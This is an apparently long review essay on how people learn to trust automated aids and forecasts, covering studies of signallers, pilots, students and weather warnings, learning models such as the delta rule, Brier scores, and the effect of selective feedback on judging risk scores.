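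One artificial situation can still be enough to test a theory. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) cites the view that internal validity (whether a study supports a causal conclusion about its own participants) may come first in testing a theory, while external validity matters more to researchers looking for regularities. The flight simulation showed that people may obey a wrong directive even when an infallible gauge contradicts it, but it couldn't show how often airline crews do so.

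Researchers rarely have a good sample of situations, so they often argue from the mechanism behind a finding. The finding should carry over if the new setting has the conditions the mechanism requires and nothing that blocks it. For example, the missed malfunctions in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment seem to have required other tasks that competed for attention, and a monitoring routine that was silent both when nothing was wrong and when it had missed a malfunction. Software that monitors hospital patients' records and alerts busy staff to high risks has both features, although its output is probabilistic. A weather forecast that someone reads before a picnic has neither. The same finding may therefore transfer to one probabilistic aid and not to another. This reasoning can fail if the account of the mechanism is wrong, so direct tests of transfer are valuable.

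### Scenarios for cadets, students and older adults

Pak compared 146 people from three groups: cadets at the US Military Academy, undergraduates, and older adults with an average age of about 70. Each person read 16 short stories about someone using a device in consumer electronics, banking, transport or health. In half the stories the device gave information, and in the other half it decided or acted. The device worked well in half the stories and badly in the rest, including one in which a rancher's weather radio warned him of a storm more than 500 miles away. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character should trust the device.

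Average trust across all participants was higher for reliable devices (5.1) than for unreliable ones (4.3), as the older research would predict. But the difference came from the students, whose ratings fell from 5.6 to 3.5. Cadets gave reliable devices 4.5 and unreliable ones 4.8, and older adults gave them 5.0 and 4.9. Neither difference was statistically significant. The cadets' trust depended on the device's role. They gave devices that supplied information 5.8 and devices that decided or acted 3.5, while the students gave them 4.5 and 4.6.

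The effect of reliability varied much more between groups than between domains. The interaction of reliability with group had a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of 0.57, compared with 0.11 for the interaction with domain. This is mildly encouraging for transfer between aids, because changing the aid is more like changing the domain than changing the user.

The study's design limits what we can conclude from this result. Each combination of domain, role and reliability had only one story, and the reliable and unreliable versions involved different products. In health, a pacemaker represented one level of reliability and an insulin pump the other, so a difference in ratings might reflect the product rather than its reliability. Pak recommends representative design, but the study's sample of devices was less representative than its sample of people.

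Participants who read scenarios also never saw a device repeatedly succeed or fail, so they could not learn from experience how reliable it was. They had nothing to lose and never had to choose whether to use it. To find out whether their answers predict behaviour, researchers would have to compare them with choices that have real consequences. Pak attributes the cadets' answers to a military culture in which people must trust authority and teammates, but did not measure this.

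### Rail signallers at work

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied signallers who had worked for at least five years with Automated Route Setting, a system that controls trains on parts of the British rail network. It sets routes from the timetable and decides which trains take priority when some are late, but it doesn't show in advance which route it will set. Signallers who disagree with it can set a route before it does or disable it on a section of track.

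Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers in four control centres, for 90 minutes at a time, and recorded every five seconds what each was doing. They then asked the signallers how much they agreed with 19 statements about the system. The signallers spent an average of 9% of their time intervening, ranging from 1% to 19%.

Signallers who intervened less than others at the same workstation reported more trust in the system. The pasteurisation plant results showed the same pattern, although the signallers were experienced professionals running real trains. Those who intervened less were also more likely to agree that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups differed on only one of six statements about reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical systems, and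 that trust in such systems may be fundamentally different from trust in laboratory automation.

Laboratory experiments compared machines of differing reliability, whereas Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who all used the same system. Reliability barely varied in their study, so it could not explain why the signallers' trust differed. Their observations therefore don't show that understanding matters more to trust than reliability does. Reliability could be the main reason that signallers trust the system at all, and understanding could be the main reason that some trust it more than others.

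The comparison was also small, with eight signallers in the low-intervention group and five in the high-intervention group. Testing 19 statements against three kinds of activity produced nine significant results out of 57, when about three would be expected by chance if trust were unrelated to behaviour. A single 90-minute session may not represent a person's habits well, since one signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days when everything ran smoothly, intervened much more on one day than on the other.

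### The lumberjack dispute

The degree of automation is how much of a task a machine takes over, from gathering information to choosing an action and carrying it out. The "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but makes performance suffer more when the machine fails. The supposed reason is that people lose track of what is going on (a loss of situation awareness).

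Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested the prediction in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 18 existing studies, and found the predicted pattern. To be included, a study had to compare degrees of automation and measure performance on the automated task, as well as either situation awareness or performance after an unexpected failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), objected that only four of the 18 studies had participants other than students. In those four, more automation went with better routine performance among airline pilots, worse routine performance among military personnel doing a task outside their expertise, and no difference among air traffic controllers or among military personnel doing a futuristic task. Only the study of controllers supplied a figure for performance after a failure, and it showed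 no relationship with the degree of automation. The study of airline pilots may still support the prediction that higher degrees of automation do more damage when they fail, since Pak cites it as evidence for this.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advised caution in applying predictions from simple work to complex work.

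Several of the researchers behind the meta-analysis replied. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), raised five objections:

1. The support system never failed. The failure was in a plant valve that did not close, and the procedure system kept working. Good support may well help a crew deal with a faulty valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself breaks down or suggests a wrong step.
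2. The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which plant parameters were important, not whether they knew the current values. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
3. When the crews rated how far the automation had left them "out of the loop", their answers fitted the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
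4. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in performance.
5. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare performance when automation works with performance when it fails.

The most serious problem is that the support system never failed, because the prediction is about such failures. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 article lists a result, apparently from the same experiment, under routine performance, which is accurate if the support worked throughout. The small number of crews could explain why some effects did not appear, but not the large rise in situation awareness. Whether that rise contradicts the prediction depends on whether knowing which parameters matter counts as situation awareness. The crews' ratings show how the automation felt to them, which may differ from how well they performed.

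Wickens and colleagues accepted that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex work, and they left open whether the lumberjack effect holds there. Studies of simple tasks, with mostly student participants, support the effect. It has hardly been tested properly with experts, but this lack of testing isn't evidence that expertise removes it.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad to help explain how people perform. They described three aviation events that challenge the narrow definition and proposed a taxonomy.

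In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) responded that people generally understand automation failure as performance below an accepted standard or expectation. It is hard to decide who sets that standard and whether the system includes the people and organisations around the machine. Hospital monitors, for example, may each work as specified but together produce so many alarms that staff become desensitised to them. Chiou warned that calling this an automation failure blames the technology, and calling it a human performance problem blames the staff, when the organisation may be responsible. Chiou therefore preferred overlapping labels to exclusive categories and saw benefits in keeping several definitions.

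In Chiou's view, Lee and See's working model of trust fits tasks that resemble signal detection, where an operator decides whether to act on a machine's output, but is inadequate for newer, more autonomous and interactive systems. This is a reason to expect limits on how far findings about trust transfer, although using many forecasts and risk scores is closer to a signal detection task than to working with those systems.

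Failure is even harder to define for forecasts, because a dry day after a 70% forecast of rain doesn't mean the forecast failed. To test whether people with more automated support recover less well when it fails (the lumberjack effect), researchers would have to corrupt the forecasts, for instance by giving a 70% chance to events that happen 30% of the time. Users might need many cases to notice the problem, so a test built around one sudden failure would not work.

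### Aircraft, targets and military pilots

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much broader group, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. They completed five practice rounds with feedback before the ten test rounds.

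In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants who got every practice round wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time after advice from an AI, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Describing the aid as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. The link between practice results and switching runs in the same direction as the result from the pasteurisation plant, where operators used automation less when they were more confident in themselves. Horowitz and Kahn's main regression, which also included the difficulty of the task and the description of the aid, accounted for about 2% of the variance in switching, while Lee's models of the plant accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the use of automation. These are very different models, but the gap suggests that a relationship can have the same direction in two settings and differ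 greatly in size.

The predicted rate of switching answers was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among complete novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and more balanced use among the knowledgeable. But switching is not in itself a sign of automation bias, because the advice may be right. The experimenters chose at random whether it was. If right and wrong advice were equally common, as the design suggests, the recommendations were no more accurate than a coin toss. Participants could not know this and relied mainly on the aid's description, so the experiment tested their response to its reputation more than to its record of accuracy.

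Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can stand in for military operators because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and nothing suggests that they would approach the task differently. But participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options. Trained operators should do much better, and skill in the practice rounds was one of the factors that affected reliance, so their reliance may differ. Including nine countries varied the people but not the task.

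*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) studied 14 military pilots and 14 novices in an F-16 simulator. Scielzo and Lin's employer, the simulation company CAE, funded the project. The participants directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. In each mission, a tablet showed the system's confidence, from 0 to 100%, that each of five objects was a real target and not a decoy. Participants could check the individual aircraft's sensor data, and after each decision they were told whether they had been right.

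This aid gave percentages, but under the rules of the exercise, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack, and the reports soon settled each case. In practice, the aid worked much like an alarm in a task with known correct answers. Trust averaged 3.82 on a five-point scale in missions where the recommendations were good or started well, and 2.37 where they were poor or started badly. Scielzo and Lin concluded that early accuracy anchors trust and that later changes make little difference. These results are less secure because the paper's table of conditions and its text give different accuracy schedules for two of the four missions.

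Scielzo and Lin reported the effect of accuracy for pilots and novices together, so their study cannot show whether the effect was equally large in both groups. Pilots reported being more ready to trust technology in general, but they were also about 17 years older on average.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators handled four tasks at once. They could hand any task to automation, on their own initiative or when a prompt suggested it. The more they used automation, the better they performed, but they used it about equally whether its reliability was 70% or 90%. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust after each trial, both measured by questionnaire,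 predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to follow prompts when their workload was high.

Short's snowfall experiments compared the same two levels of reliability, and participants relied more on the better aid. Short tested 371 people in total, whereas the aviator study had only 17 participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The aviators also had only a few minutes per trial to notice the difference in reliability during demanding work, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that they may have considered even 70% good enough. The different results therefore do not establish that experts are less sensitive to reliability than other people, or that reliability matters more for forecasts than for cockpit automation.

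### From differences between people to differences between aids

Short's participants and the Army aviators differed in expertise, but their aids and tasks also differed. To find out whether the kind of aid matters, researchers would have to give the same people both a conventional alarm and a forecast. They would have to test both novices and experts to see whether the answer depends on expertise.

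Without such an experiment, combining the known differences is guesswork. Suppose that better reliability raises reliance by 20 percentage points among students with an alarm, by 10 among experts with the same alarm, and by 12 among students with a forecast. If the differences add, the effect among experts with a forecast will be two points (20 − 10 − 8). If they multiply, it will be six (20 × 0.5 × 0.6). If experts understand forecasts in a way that students don't, it could be more than 12. Pak's results are a reason to doubt simple addition, because the device's role had a large effect on cadets' trust and almost none on students'.

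A difference between students and experts is therefore not evidence of a difference between kinds of aid, but the reason for it may be relevant. Whether an aid gives probabilities has little to do with the difference if cadets differ from students because of military culture, but it matters a great deal if experts differ because they have learned when a machine fails. The signallers could watch their system set one route after another, and over the years they came to see it as good in normal running and poor during disruption. Even long-standing users of a weather forecast learn much less about how good it is. When users learn so little about an aid, experts may still judge it much as novices do, and findings from students may transfer to them better than to experts who use conventional automation.

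## How users learn how good an aid is

Models of trust in automation usually treat trust as a running judgement that each new success or failure revises. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, set out Lee and Moray's trust transfer function for the pasteurisation plant:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

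T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance, F records whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random noise. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and the φ terms determine how much the previous trial affects current trust. The T(t−1) term carries the effect of a fault over into later trials. In Gao and Lee's later, simpler model, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way from its previous level towards what the operator currently believes the automation can do.

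Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray's equation needs performance and faults as inputs, which may restrict it to the experiment it came from. For example, if a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, it isn't clear whether to count that as a fault.

### Learning from plain successes and failures

Three experiments on classifying ships tracked this learning case by case. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) reported two of them in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, and Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed all three in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* The participants were 260 students at the University of Western Australia, and the reanalysis included 240 of them. They used fixed rules to sort vessels on a map into six types, such as cargo vessel. For each vessel, they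 rated their confidence in their own answer, saw an automated recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned the right answer. They then moved a slider to estimate how likely the automation was to classify the next vessel correctly.

The automation's reliability changed without warning. In the first experiment, it began at 90% or 60% and changed to 75% after 40 vessels. In the second, it either alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels or stayed at 75%. In the third, it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 vessels and then returned to 90%.

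Students' estimates moved towards the true reliability, but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The latest case had a large effect on their estimates. Students who had been through a spell of low reliability gave lower estimates even after the automation had recovered. Reliance depended on a comparison, as in the pasteurisation plant, with students accepting more advice when they rated the automation's reliability above their own.

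The delta rule is a simple model of such learning:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. Suppose someone's estimate is 0.90 and their learning rate is 0.1. After one error, the estimate falls to 0.90 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.90) = 0.81. It then takes about six correct answers in a row to bring it back to 0.90. The rule is effectively a weighted average of past results, with a weight of 0.1 on the latest, 0.09 on the one before it, 0.081 on the one before that, and so on.

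Strickland and colleagues compared this rule with a Bayesian model that assumes the aid's reliability is fixed and so weights every case equally. Leaving prior beliefs aside, the model estimates reliability at 0.90 after nine correct answers in ten, and another error lowers this to 9/11, or 0.82. After 90 correct answers in 100, the estimate is also 0.90, but another error lowers it only to 90/101, or 0.89. The delta rule lowers the estimate by nine points in both cases, so it adapts quickly if the aid has changed but overreacts if it hasn't. A Bayesian model that allowed for changes in reliability would also give recent cases more weight, so the comparison tests the assumption that reliability is fixed, not Bayesian reasoning in general.

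The best-fitting model was a "two-kernel" delta rule, in which a person keeps a slow and a fast estimate of how good the aid is. The person reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed. In one group, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, the average threshold was 0.31 and the average starting estimate was 0.78. With these values, a first error lowers the slow estimate to 0.76 and the fast one to 0.51. The gap of 0.25 is below the threshold, so the person reports 0.76. A second error lowers the estimates to 0.73 and 0.33. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so the person reports 0.33. One correct answer then brings the gap back below the threshold, and the person reports 0.74.

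This model ranked first in seven of the eight experimental conditions, on a measure that penalises models for extra parameters. In the eighth, the result depended on one participant with unusual responses. Individual participants differed in which model was best, and 83% had a clear best model. Within that group, one of the two delta rules was best for between 26% and 61% of people, depending on the condition, and the fixed-reliability Bayesian model for at most 9%. In the condition with the smallest drop in reliability, a model with no learning was best for 47%.

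Giving extra weight to recent cases did not help these students between shifts. The experimenters had fixed the number of correct answers in each short block, so an error made the next answer slightly more likely to be right. Outside the laboratory, the same habit can help, because a change in the weather or an attack on a system's software may make old cases a poor guide.

Old evidence also fades in other models, though by a different mechanism. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, assume that people recall similar past cases and blend their outcomes, and that recent and often repeated experiences come to mind most readily. If the aid's reliability is constant, a delta rule with learning rate α retains enough evidence to make the estimate about as precise as a plain average of (2 − α)/α cases. That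 is 19 cases for a learning rate of 0.1, and roughly 50 to 200 for the average slow rates in the ship experiments, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.04.

### Trust that did not follow reliability

The students in the ship experiments had immediate feedback on every case, but feedback alone may not explain their learning. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) found no such learning in people's trust, even though participants also got immediate feedback. The 80 participants, recruited online, judged whether an image had more orange or more blue pixels when the split was 51 to 49. They saw an automated recommendation, agreed or disagreed with it, and then saw the correct answer. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points or fell from 100% to 50%.

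Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated system" after every ten images. Those who began with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, and trust did not change with reliability in either group. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), an earlier experiment without feedback, also found that trust stayed flat, but it found no difference between the groups. The 2025 difference is less certain than it looks, because the test has 452 degrees of freedom from only 80 people, which suggests that it treated repeated ratings by the same person as independent.

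Differences in what the studies measured may explain part of the conflict with the ship experiments. A person can notice more errors and lower their numerical estimate of the chance that the next answer is right without changing their general attitude to the system. The changes in reliability also differed in size. The ship classifier's reliability dropped by up to 60 points at once, while the colour aid's moved by ten.

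Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, so they were evidently following it. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as complacency, but the images were so hard to judge that copying the aid was sensible for most of the experiment. Even at 50% reliability, participants who would otherwise have guessed lost no accuracy by copying it.

### What changes when the output is a probability

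All these learning models need someone to mark each output as right or wrong. If a user marks a 70% forecast of rain as wrong whenever the day is dry, two well-calibrated 70% forecasts in a row will both be marked wrong 9% of the time, provided the days are independent. In the two-kernel example, two errors in a row lowered the reported estimate to 0.33.

Meteorologists have long used the Brier score to judge forecasts without classing them as right or wrong. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 0.7 forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²). A 0.8 forecast scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't.

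If the true chance of rain is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) reflects uncertainty that no forecaster can avoid. The term (f − p)² is the penalty for a forecast f that differs from the true chance p. When the true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.01, for an expected score of 0.22.

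This difference of 0.01 is very hard to notice from experience. The forecast of 0.8 is worse, but it gets the better score on every rainy day, which is seven days in ten. It has a 38% chance of having the better overall score after ten days, and about an 11% chance after 100 days.

The number of cases needed to tell the two forecasts apart follows from how much the difference between their scores varies. On a rainy day the forecast of 0.8 does better by 0.05, and on a dry day it does worse by 0.15. These values are 0.20 apart, so the standard deviation of the difference is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. The standard error of the average difference over n days is 0.092/√n. A one-sided 5% test requires an observed difference of at least 1.645 standard errors. To have an 80% chance (the test's power) of getting one, the true difference must be larger than that by another 0.842, or 2.487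 standard errors in total. Therefore

n = (2.487 × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 520

Now take an aid that gives plain right or wrong answers. It should be right 80% of the time but is right only 70% of the time. The standard deviation of a single result is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 if the aid meets the standard and √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.458 if it doesn't. The same test then requires

n = [(1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.458) / 0.1]² ≈ 109

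A correction for the fact that errors come in whole numbers raises this to about 120.

Part of the gap between 520 and 120 comes from a difference in the questions, not in the kind of output. The larger figure is for deciding which of two forecasters is better, and the smaller one is for deciding whether one aid falls short of a standard. A user who counted how often it rained on days with an 80% forecast would also need about 120 such days to discover that the true rate was 70%. But forecasts vary from day to day. If they were spread evenly over ten values, the user would have to record about 1,200 forecasts to collect 120 at one value, whereas every output of the plain aid counts towards a single total.

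Few people keep such records, and a memory equivalent to 50 or 200 cases is too short to replace them. Someone who learned by the delta rule at the corresponding learning rates would never become certain enough to tell the two forecasts apart by their scores, no matter how many years they used them.

Scores also depend on how predictable the events are. A forecaster who says 0.8 when the true chance is 0.9 has an expected score of 0.10, which is far better than the 0.21 of a forecaster who correctly says 0.7. A user who compares two aids on different events may therefore prefer the one whose events are easier to predict.

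### Outcomes that come late, never, or only for some cases

In the cases so far, the user soon learned the outcome. A judge who starts using a risk score that predicts reoffending within two years won't have complete results for two years, and by then the developers may have revised the score. Users never learn some outcomes. For example, someone who follows advice to stay in a job doesn't find out how the other career would have gone.

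Feedback can also be selective, meaning that the user's own decision determines which outcomes become visible. A judge who uses a risk score can see its misses, when a released defendant absconds, but not its false alarms, because the court never learns whether a detained defendant would have returned.

Selective feedback can make an accurate score look wrong. Suppose that 500 defendants receive a high-risk score and that 40% of them, or 200, would miss their hearings if released. A judge uses information that the score leaves out to choose the 100 who seem safest and releases them. Only 20 of these miss their hearings. The judge sees a failure rate of 20% instead of the 40% the score implied, and may conclude that the score greatly exaggerates risk. But the score was accurate for all 500, and the rate was lower because the judge chose well. More cases of the same kind would strengthen the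 mistaken conclusion.

Seeing outcomes only for released defendants also makes learning slower. If a court handles ten high-risk defendants a month and releases two of them, it would take five years to see 120 outcomes.

Distrust can cut off feedback in the same way. In the search task that Lebiere and colleagues modelled, people looked for a target in aerial images using one of two pointers. An automated pointer appeared at once and was right 70% of the time, while a human commander's pointer took five seconds but was always right. A person who switched permanently to the commander after a run of errors by the automated pointer would get no further evidence about its accuracy. Distrustful operators in the pasteurisation plant could still watch the controllers, and the ship and colour experiments showed participants the right answer whether or not they had accepted the advice. The findings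 from the plant and these experiments therefore describe learning under more complete feedback than a judge gets.

### False alarms in weather warnings

Feedback on weather warnings is much more complete, since anyone can see whether the storm came. The worry is that people will lose too much trust in the warnings when no storm follows, which is usually called the cry-wolf effect. In ordinary alarm systems, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, the many false alarms caused by low thresholds can make operators respond more slowly and less often. Findings are mixed even for such alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low.

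*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the effect with forecasts of freezing temperatures. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a decision aid. A chapter of LeClerc's (2014) doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, covers what appears to be the same experiment and gives the full results for 354 students over 60 simulated nights. Salting cost $1,000 and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was 20% or more. The aid recommended salting at a different threshold in each of four groups.

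The table gives the advice each group received and the group's average trust in the forecasts on a scale from 1 to 6. The missed freezes and the shares of correct advice are calculated from LeClerc's counts.

| Aid recommends salting if the chance of freezing is at least | Nights with a recommendation to salt | False alarms | Missed freezes | Nights with correct advice | Total cost of following the advice | Average trust |
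|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 37% | $56,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 48% | $55,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | $60,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 68% | $70,000 | 2.76 |

The best advice was wrong more often than it was right, and 64% of its 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms. The 40% threshold gave correct advice most often, but following it cost $10,000 more than salting every night. Students still trusted it at least as much as the best advice. Their trust rose with the share of nights on which the aid was right. The older literature measures reliability by this share, but it was a poor guide to the value of the advice.

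Students distinguished between the thresholds more in their behaviour than in their ratings. LeClerc compared how often students with advice and people without it took the action the aid recommended. Advice increased this by about 16% at the 20% and 30% thresholds and 5% at the 10% threshold, but did not increase it at the 40% threshold. LeClerc suggests that the missed freezes put students off the 40% advice. Students also did better than they would have by always following that advice, so they must have overridden it on some of the nights when it wrongly recommended leaving the roads untreated.

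Lowering the false-alarm rate from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decision quality among students who received only advice. Stating the probability of freezing alongside the advice improved decisions in every group. All four false-alarm rates were between 53% and 68%, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to an aid that rarely gives false alarms. But high rates are hard to avoid when missing an event is much worse than taking a precaution. For example, if a perfectly calibrated aid recommends salting when the chance of freezing is exactly 20%, four in five of those recommendations will be false alarms.

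Studies of real tornado warnings have produced conflicting evidence about the effects of false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, had already described research on the question as incomplete and inconclusive.

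The survey casts doubt on the idea that people learn a warning system's record and adjust to it. Residents' beliefs about the share of false alarms did not correlate with the actual share in their county, and residents generally overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Those who believed the share was higher were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. The casualty data have an advantage over the survey because they record what happened in real tornadoes. But if residents don't know their local record, something other than an accurate estimate of it must explain why more false alarms go with more casualties. People may respond to a few memorable warnings, or areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that the analysis did not capture.

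### Whether people forgive unpredictable weather

The reason for an error may matter more than the number of errors. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that people are most likely to stop complying when they see alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and that authorities should present alerts as signs of raised risk. This fits Short's suggestion that users forgive errors caused by unpredictable weather more readily than errors caused by a faulty algorithm.

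Short's two snowfall experiments at Colorado State University compared these kinds of error. Participants saw some forecasts alone and others with symbols for temperature, humidity, air pressure and the storm's direction. In the first experiment, the symbols matched the forecast even when it was wrong, as if the weather had been unpredictable. In the second, they matched the actual snowfall, as if the algorithm had misread good data.

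The kind of error made little difference. Trust on individual trials, reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly between the experiments. Participants' final trust ratings, given after ten forecasts from the same source, were somewhat lower when the algorithm was at fault (p = 0.04). This is doubtful evidence that people forgive noise, because the drop seemed to come mainly from forecasts without the symbols, where participants could not tell one kind of error from the other. Nobody told them why forecasts failed, and several found the symbols confusing. A better test would explain the cause of each error and randomly assign people to one of the two kinds.

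### Giving users the record

If users learn so little about an aid's reliability from experience, someone else can measure it for them. A weather service, for example, can check the calibration of thousands of past forecasts and publish the result. A user can read this in a few seconds but would need years to discover it alone. Short recommends telling users how reliable an aid is so that they spend less time working it out.

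Brief experience with an aid can mislead users about its accuracy. Short's participants whose forecasts were 90% reliable remembered errors on 16% to 18% of occasions, well above the true 10%, while those whose forecasts were 70% reliable remembered about 32%, close to the true 30%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people often underestimate imperfect automation because they expect it to be perfect and errors stand out. The small sample also explains part of the gap. Each person saw only 20 forecasts, of which two were wrong in the 90% group. Someone who initially considered every error rate equally likely should then estimate the rate at (2 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 14%. A published record of the aid's accuracy would correct both the bias and the overestimate that reasonably follows from a small sample.

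People who are told how accurate an aid has been do not simply adopt that figure. In the third ship experiment, the researchers told students that the automation had been right 90% of the time. Strickland and colleagues inferred that the students' starting estimates averaged between 77% and 84%, which is below 90% but higher than in most of the groups without this information, which ranged from 58% to 78%. The slider may have held the estimates down, because it returned to 50% before each judgment. Despite having been told the record, students who saw the automation go through a bad spell continued to rate it lower after its accuracy returned to 90%.

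That wariness was reasonable, because a record describes the past and these students had just learned that the automation could change. Users can still notice such changes from their own experience, but a breakdown is much easier to detect in a reliable aid than in a forecaster. If an aid is right 90% of the time, the probability of five or more errors in ten cases is about 0.2%, so a user who sees them has good reason to suspect a fault. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, at least five will be dry about 15% of the time even if the forecasts are well calibrated. Users of forecasts therefore need someone to keep checking the record after they first receive it.

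An aid's overall record can also hide how well it performs on the cases that matter to a particular user. Strickland and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that an algorithm does badly for patients with certain symptoms. In their experiments, the automation's errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so participants had no such pattern to learn. Where errors do follow a pattern, a doctor who has noticed it may know something that the published average doesn't show.

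A compiled track record works well for showing users how good weather forecasts are, because a service issues many forecasts and the outcome of each becomes known. It works less well for pretrial risk scores. A record of released defendants, however large, has the same gap as a judge's own experience, because neither shows what detained defendants would have done if released. An individual judge can't fill this gap from the bench, but researchers could partly fill it where courts randomly assign similar cases to strict and lenient judges, since the lenient judges release some defendants whom the strict ones would detain.

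## How users combine an aid's evidence with their own

Even users who know exactly how accurate an aid has been must decide how far to follow it when they have evidence of their own. A radiologist may look at a scan before seeing the software's assessment, and a farmer may look at the sky before reading the forecast. Probability theory determines how much the aid's output should change their minds, so researchers can compare people's performance with an aid to the best possible performance with it. In laboratory tasks, people usually fall well short of that best, and the shortfall is largest when the aid is good.

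### How much an aid should change a person's mind

Suppose that an aid is right 93% of the time, whether or not a target is present. Someone who is 60% sure that a target is present sees the output "no target". Their initial odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1. The aid produces this output in 7% of cases with a target and 93% of cases without one, so it multiplies the odds by 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. The new odds are about 0.11 to 1, so the person should now consider a target only about 10% likely. If the aid were right 70% of the time, the same output would multiply the odds by 0.3/0.7, and the probability should fall to about 39%.

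Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

combined log odds = person's log odds + aid's log odds − base-rate log odds

The last term is zero when a target is present in half of all cases. Otherwise it corrects for counting the base rate twice, since both probabilities already include it if they are well calibrated. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a farmer judges from the sky that today's chance of rain is 70%. A forecast based on separate evidence also gives 70%. Each source alone raises the probability from 30% to 70%, so together they should raise it to about 93%.

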